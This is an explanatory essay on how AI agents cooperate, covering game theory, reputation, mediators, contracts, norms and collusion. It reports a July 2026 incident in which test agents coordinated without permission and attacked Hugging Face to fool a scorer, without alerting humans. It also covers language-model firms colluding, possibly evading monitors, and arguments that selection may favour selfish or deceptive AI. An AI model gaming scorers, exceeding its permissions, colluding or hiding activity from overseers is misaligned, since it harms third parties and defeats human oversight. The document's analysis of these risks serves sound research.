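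Identical weights do make copies likely to choose alike, which can also favour cooperation. Suppose a player in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma expects its partner to make the same choice as itself with probability s. Its expected payoff is 3s if it cooperates and s + 5(1 − s) if it defects, so cooperation looks better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. In the donation game the condition is

(2s − 1)b > c,

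which is Hamilton's rule, the condition for kinship, with 2s − 1 in place of r.

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should reason this way. Its choice doesn't cause its partner's, and defecting earns more whatever the partner does. But copies that cooperate with each other get 3 each, while copies that defect get 1. Selection can favour the cooperative copies whichever side is right, provided that players mostly meet copies of themselves.

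Language models seem to respond to correlation between their own choices and a partner's. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. The models' apparent preference for copies of themselves came from their expectation that the partner would choose as they did. They cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

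If agents cooperate with those similar to themselves, a defector could exploit them by pretending to be similar. Even genuine copies may behave differently if their users give them different instructions. Different models can also react in opposite ways to the same instruction, as they did when Za and colleagues told them to be rational. A few trial questions might help an agent judge how a stranger will behave. With 5 to 10 calibration scenarios, Za and colleagues could account for about half the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios, so an agent relying on this method could still make serious mistakes.

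### Agents that gave up their own tasks

In July 2026, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI security test worked together without permission, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes the incident. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve some data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

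Much of this cooperation required no sacrifice, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. But some experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its task, and others produced results only after the run had ended. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to find volunteers who had little budget left, and the recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated until others urged it to go ahead. It concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR couldn't establish how that experiment ended.

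Many volunteers thought they had spoiled their chances by seeing the answer in a way the scorer would reject. OpenAI's scorer didn't check for this, but the belief made them think they had little to lose by volunteering. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 1% chance of success left, and that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. Then its loss c is 0.01 and the others' total gain b is 3, so volunteering makes sense if the agent cares more than 1/300 as much about another's success as about its own.

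Agents with more to lose could be less generous. One agent was the first to propose reporting back on the scorer after a run ended, but it cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work because it judged the risk to its task too high.

Selection during the test can't explain the sacrifices, since no agent gained copies of itself by helping. Explicit trades were rare, so direct reciprocity also explains little. METR noticed no free-riding, but it may have missed some because AI agents, which were often unreliable, read most of the transcripts. Similarity made cooperation easier. One agent gave its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a larger budget, calling the newcomer an "exact duplicate". Agents also understood each other's cryptic messages surprisingly well, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models.

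In i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026), Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses about the agents' sacrifices. Agents trained to be agreeable may be easy to persuade, they may have learned solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. Persuasion can't be the whole explanation, because some agents started risky experiments before anyone recruited them. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, so training may have reinforced this kind of help, but METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose.

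The agents' cooperation worked against the people they were supposed to serve. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. As with price-fixing by sellers, the agents would have done less harm if they had been less willing to help each other.

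### Agents that can read each other's code

An agent that can inspect its partner's program has less need to guess what the partner will do. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. If one player submits anything else, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

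Requiring identical code makes cooperation fragile, because one extra space would cause both programs to defect. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less fragile program in 2019. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, every chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, so both always cooperate. If ε is 5%, the chain is 19 simulations long on average.

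This program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p against an opponent that cooperates with probability p. With the usual payoffs, the opponent does best by always cooperating as long as ε is below 1/3. If ε is 5%, an opponent that always defects would average 1.2 points, compared with 3 for one that always cooperates.

Animals can't read each other's brains, so they have no equivalent. Language models don't fit the theory neatly either, because nobody can predict a model's next move by reading its weights, as they could by reading a few lines of code. A partner could run a copy of the model instead, but it would need the model's exact instructions and some assurance that nobody would change them before the real game. Agents could avoid part of this problem by writing short programs to play for them, as in the studies by Willis and colleagues, and showing each other the programs. Each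 agent would still have to verify that the program it saw was the one that would run.

Open code can also help agents cooperate at other people's expense. Two sellers' programs could read each other's code and charge high prices from the first sale. A regulator looking for price cuts followed by retaliation would find none.

### Assigned goals, cheap names and sudden updates

In biology, b (what the recipient gains) and c (what the helper loses) are changes in reproductive success, and an animal can't redefine them. An AI agent's goal depends on its training and instructions. A company that runs two agents can tell both to maximise their combined result. If they follow that instruction, the dilemma disappears, even without repeated interaction or reputation. Agents that work for rival users have no common employer to give them that instruction.

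An agent's name identifies it less reliably than an animal's body does. An agent can take a new name after it defects, or use another agent's name. After one agent in the OpenAI incident accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, which others could use to check that later messages came from the same sender. But a signature can't show whether the agent behind a new key behaved badly under an old one. At least one agent also seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

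Developers can edit an agent between rounds, so its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do. Suppose there is a 40% chance before each new round that an update makes a partner disregard earlier rounds. If the probability of another round is 0.9, the probability of another round in which the partner still responds to past behaviour is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For reciprocity to sustain cooperation, the benefit to the recipient must then be at least 1.85 times what the cooperator gives up (c), instead of 1.11 times.

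*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than anything else, but each developer's models also changed greatly over time. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations of OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. GPT-5 Nano's small size may account for some of OpenAI's fall. Even so, a new model's developer is a much weaker guide to its behaviour than parentage usually is to an animal's.

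A developer can also withdraw a model and remove all its copies at once, even if they are outcompeting their rivals. Natural selection has no equivalent to this power. Hendrycks and his critics mainly disagree about whether people will keep this power and use it well.

### Whether selection will make AI selfish

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* rests on the premises that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if it tends to spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. He expects competition to push companies and armed forces to give AI systems more decisions and less oversight. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and companies will copy it. A few careful developers can't prevent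 this if less careful ones outcompete them.

Hendrycks then argues that the routes to cooperation would favour AIs over people. Reciprocity between people and AIs would last only while people had something useful to offer. Kin selection would lead AIs to favour each other, because they are far more similar to each other than to us. (The paper states Hamilton's rule backwards, but this doesn't affect the point.) Groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed groups once people stopped contributing, and competition between groups can be vicious, as it is between chimpanzee troops. He also doubts that greater intelligence would make AIs moral, because that would require moral truths that reason can discover, that are good for humans, and that AIs choose to act on.

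His point about kinship is open to the objection above that shared weights don't automatically mean shared success. His point about reciprocity is stronger. If people can offer an AI almost nothing in return for its help, the benefit to the AI, b, is close to zero, and no value of w or q can make reciprocity worthwhile.

Boudry and Friederich compare developers to dog breeders and reply that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents take more control of it. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations on several dimensions, such as how faithfully they copy traits and how consistently small changes in traits have small effects on fitness. But they agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision could be gravely dangerous.

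A separate argument, which their reply doesn't address, is that an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power because this would help it reach the goal. Boudry responds in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) extends the comparison with breeding, arguing that AI is likely to become submissive and flattering instead of domineering because people select it for usefulness. On this view, the danger is that AI will confirm users' unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. But Hendrycks points out that a system can also spread by only appearing useful. In El and Zou's experiment, training on what an audience preferred usually made messages more misleading. Selection by people can therefore favour deception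 even if it doesn't make an AI want to dominate anyone.

Developers also select for more than good behaviour. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where some of the researchers behind *Evolvable AI* work, expects selection to increase AI's cognitive capacity, which may erode human control. Dog breeders face less of this problem because they can breed a gentler dog without also making it better at outwitting its owner.

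For selection to favour helpful AI behaviour, human control has to be accurate as well as strong. As with indirect reciprocity, rewards have to reach the right recipients often enough. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI lineages that reproduce more slowly when they behave in ways that benefit people. People can make up for this by restoring helpful systems after failures or giving them more resources. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because lineages that mix the two grow faster in the long run than those that do only one. But if too much of this support goes to the wrong systems, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even when AIs can't restore themselves.

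The critics have the better case for now, because people still decide which models to train, run and withdraw. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* also predicts that people will decide which lineages get computing resources, at least initially. Hendrycks's argument becomes stronger if AIs gain control of those resources, or if people can no longer tell which systems are helping them. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to create the second condition on a small scale by making failed or improper work look successful to the program that judged it.

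## Rules that make cooperation pay for self-interested agents

People who can't control which agents others deploy can sometimes set the rules for how those agents interact. The owner of a marketplace or shared API, for example, may be able to make cooperation the best choice even for a selfish agent. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four such rules: repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts. None of them removes any of the agents' original moves or adds money from outside.

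The examples below use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so a cooperator gives up 1 and its partner gains 2.

### What each rule asks of an agent

Repetition pairs an agent with the same partner many times and shows it the partner's earlier moves. Neither side commits to anything, so an agent that cooperates first may lose by it. Suppose both agents cooperate until one defects, and then defect forever. An agent that always cooperates earns 2/(1 − w) in total. One that defects at the start earns 3 immediately and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

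2/(1 − w) ≥ 3 + w/(1 − w), or w ≥ 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues used w = 0.8 in their main experiments. Cooperating then earns 10 points and defecting earns 7.

When cooperation depends on reputation, an agent gets a new partner each round and sees how that partner treated others. But if agent A defects against B because B is a known cheat, a list of A's moves shows only that A defected, and A's next partner may wrongly punish it. A fairer rule gives an agent a bad reputation only for defecting against partners in good standing. To apply this rule, an agent also needs the records of its partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.

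Mediation lets an agent hand its decision to a third party that has published its plan. A suitable mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. The table gives an agent's payoff under this plan.

| | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
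| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the partner delegates too. Cooperation can therefore work even in a single round, as it does for programs that read each other's code. The agents don't have to read code, but they must trust the mediator to follow its plan.

A contract can make payments between agents depend on their moves. Suppose two agents agree that a defector pays its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 2. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does, and the same holds for any payment above 1. If both agents cooperate, neither pays anything. The risks are that an agent signs bad terms or that its partner never pays.

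### Six agents in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played three other games:

- **Traveler's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, each seller gets the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other.
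- **Trust game:** One player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.
- **Public goods:** Three players play the usual game, with contributions that grow by half.

Agents saw the last three rounds under repetition and reputation. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The table rescales payoffs so that 0% means everyone defected and 100% means everyone cooperated. The figures for individual games come from the published average payoffs.

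| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No added rule** | 10% | 6% | 9% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 36% | 89% | 33% | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 41% | 4% | 67% | 17% | 32% | not run |
| **Reputation, fuller records** | 36% | 2% | 43% | 10% | 23% | not run |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 67% | 81% | 47% | 70% | 100% |
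| **Contracts** | 84% | 71% | 78% | 88% | 80% | 100% |

Without an added rule, every agent except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The rules raised cooperation without changing the agents' goal. In their written explanations, agents mostly justified their choices by citing their own payoff.

Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game, probably because a payment penalises only the free rider, while retaliation in a repeated game also hurts the third player. Mediation can fail if even one of the three players doesn't delegate to the mediator, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't delegate.

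The agents handled reputation badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma, when agents saw only the partner's record, welfare fell from 54% to 32% as w rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though longer interactions should make a good reputation more valuable. Fuller records also lowered cooperation on average, although in theory they help agents judge partners fairly. This is evidence against giving these models raw histories, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test a system that works out each agent's standing for the models.

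Payoffs can be unequal even when their average is high. With contracts in the public goods game, Qwen averaged 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all contribute. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely.

### Why selection helps under some rules

The last column of the table shows what happens when users move to agents that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six agents and ran 1,000 steps of the replicator dynamics.

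Without an added rule, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The other agents exploited it, so it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected. Selection then removed GPT-4o, which left the others with nobody to exploit, and average welfare fell from 7% to 2%.

Under mediation, GPT-4o again earned the least, but now because it often failed to cooperate. It averaged 24% cooperation, compared with 87% for Gemini with reasoning. In some explanations, it identified delegating as the best choice but then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. As GPT-4o disappeared from the population, the remaining agents met cooperative partners more often and everyone's payoff rose. The replicator dynamics are the same in both cases, but the rule changes which behaviour earns the most.

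The same happened under repetition and contracts. Selection under reputation could not be simulated this way, because partners changed every round and no pair of agents had its own payoff.

Selection here could act only on six existing agents. In García and van Veelen's simulations, where new strategies kept appearing, cooperation repeatedly collapsed. An agent trained to exploit these rules, perhaps by proposing contracts with hidden disadvantages, would be a harder test of them than GPT-4o was.

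### What the theorem leaves open

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that all four rules can support cooperation among rational agents. If a game has a Nash equilibrium that leaves every player worse off than some other combination of moves would, adding any one of the rules creates an equilibrium in which the players get the better payoffs. Repetition and reputation require a high enough w, and reputation also requires complete records that include partners' partners. No agent in such an equilibrium can gain by deviating at any stage, so the threats that support it are credible.

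However, universal defection is also an equilibrium under every rule. If everyone else defects and ignores the mediator or rejects the contract, a single agent gains nothing by acting differently. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that agents will reach it. It also does not distinguish between the four rules, although welfare in the experiment ranged from 23% to 80% depending on the rule.

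One reason for the gap may be that cooperating first under repetition is riskier than delegating to the mediator described above. If its partner defects, an agent that delegates gets 1, the same as if it had defected, while an agent that cooperates first under repetition gets 0.

### Norms and punishment

These rules need someone to set them up, but agents can also make and enforce rules themselves. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that fish in a shared lake. Each agent chooses how hard to fish and must eat a fixed amount every round. The fish population recovers more slowly when few fish are left. Agents can learn from more successful peers, vote on a norm for everyone, and give up some of their own wealth to punish another agent.

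Punishment curbed overfishing among agents that followed fixed formulas. When Gupta and colleagues switched it off after 15 rounds, the agents overfished and the fish stock collapsed sooner. But punishment has its own free-rider problem, because every agent benefits when another uses its own resources to punish. A platform can avoid this problem by fining agents itself.

Language-model agents wrote their norms in ordinary sentences and judged for themselves whether others had broken them. Societies that could vote on norms but not learn from their peers lasted 27 rounds on average, out of a maximum of 50. Those that could learn from their peers but not vote lasted about 18, and those that could do neither lasted 16. Copying successful peers may spread overfishing, since the agents that catch the most look successful until the fish run out. All these societies could still punish, so the comparison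 doesn't measure how much punishment contributed.

### Contracts that agents negotiate

The contracts in *CoopEval* cover games with a handful of possible moves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complicated task. Two copies of a model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with red chips and the other with blue. They could promise to supply chips for each other's steps, but could break their promises. Across six models, agents broke 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

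On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players finished 61% of the time without a contract, 79% when a computer program enforced one, and 46% when the contract stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many steps as the programmed ones, but usually not enough to finish. Agents with an ordinary-language contract more often assumed it was sufficient and turned down the extra deals they needed.

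Bargaining power also mattered on boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not. Programmed contracts raised the weaker player's average reward there by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant gain, so a selfish agent in the stronger position would have little reason to sign. When agents instead negotiated over who would pay whom for finishing, 39% of these boards ended with an agreement that paid only one side, and enforcement makes agents keep unfair agreements too.

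### What real markets supply

Outside a simulation, reputation needs identities that last and records that others can check. Contracts need payments that someone can enforce, and mediation needs a third party that both sides trust. By late 2026, several standards for commerce between agents offered parts of this. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, describe three of them:

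- **x402**, which launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data or computing power as part of a web request.
- **ERC-8004**, proposed in August 2025, gives an agent an identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Clients can attach feedback to the identifier.
- **ERC-8183**, proposed in early 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts or rejects the work.

The table compares these standards with what the rules require.

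| Requirement | Available by late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Persistent identity** | ERC-8004 identifiers | A required link to an accountable owner |
| **Records** | Public feedback under ERC-8004 | Widespread use and an agreed way to score feedback |
| **Enforceable payments** | x402 payments and ERC-8183 escrow | Penalties for defecting outside an escrowed job |
| **Trusted mediator** | ERC-8183 evaluators | A party that chooses moves for both sides |

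Payments had the most backing. Dautner (2026), in *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*, reports that American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe had joined the x402 effort by July. Identity and reputation lagged. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites studies that found many ERC-8004 registrations were placeholders and few agents had much of a record. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single standard will win, so an agent's record in one system may not transfer to another.

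The most serious gap is that agents can replace their identities. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating, but also more to steal. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 for clients, earns a 5% fee, could steal 60% of the money, and would need $50 to start again under a new name. Cheating brings it $600 − $50 = $550 immediately, compared with $50 for honest work. The prospect of future earnings might still keep it honest, but this is less likely if it can quickly rebuild a reputation.

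Gatta and colleagues therefore consider requiring a stake, a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. A stake of $500 would reduce the immediate gain from cheating to $50, the same as the fee. This comparison leaves out the expense of doing the job well and what the agent could have earned with the deposit, both of which make honest work less attractive. A stake works only if someone can reliably detect cheating.

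### Better rules or better-natured agents

Developers can instead train agents to care about others, or users can instruct them to. But, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, this depends on the goodwill of everyone who builds or runs an agent. One company's generous agent may support a rival's selfish one. Selection can then remove the generous agent, as GPT-4o's results without added rules show.

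Willingness to cooperate also varies greatly between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models in the prisoner's dilemma and found that each one either cooperated far more than the 20% to 50% range reported for people or didn't cooperate at all. In a market with both kinds, the models that don't cooperate would have plenty of partners to exploit.

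Agents with altruistic norms can also make poor decisions. In Gupta and colleagues' simulation, some agents that started with such norms caught so few fish that they starved, even though the lake was recovering quickly.

But rules can't entirely replace good character, because no contract covers every situation and enforcement requires evidence that may not exist. In Wyse and colleagues' game, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept nearly all its promises without any contract, and both copies finished on 82% of boards. A trustworthy agent is most valuable where enforcement is weakest, as in a single deal with a stranger. Training for conditional cooperation, such as Advantage Alignment, suits competitive settings better than training for unconditional generosity, because the agents it produces stop helping partners that exploit them.

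When agents serve rival users, rules are a safer basis for cooperation than prosocial training, because they can work even when nobody knows how the other agents were trained. Prosocial training is still a useful addition, and it may be the only option until agents can be identified and rules enforced more reliably.

### When cooperation is collusion

Rules that help agents cooperate can also help them collude. Two sellers could sign a contract under which whoever cuts prices pays the other, or let a mediator set both prices. Customers are protected by the sellers' temptation to undercut each other, and either arrangement would remove it. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

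A designer can respond by changing the game again, this time to make collusion unprofitable. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two language-model firms repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Firms in such a market can collude by specialising in different goods, so that neither has a competitor. The researchers ran 90 simulations under each of three conditions. With no restrictions, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A ban in the firms' instructions lowered this only to 44%, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more on average with the ban than without it.

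In the third condition, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. Penalties were based on what firms did, so they didn't require proof of an agreement.

The improvement for customers may be smaller than that figure suggests. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for some of that fall. The program also looked for specialisation and market concentration, the same signs the researchers used to measure collusion. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping output low and prices high.

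The objection is therefore a reason to control who can use these rules and for what purpose. A marketplace could allow contracts between a buyer and a seller but ban them between competing sellers. Regulators may find a published mediator or a programmed contract easier to inspect than pricing programs that learn to collude without any agreement. Private contracts and agents that switch names after a fine would be harder to police.
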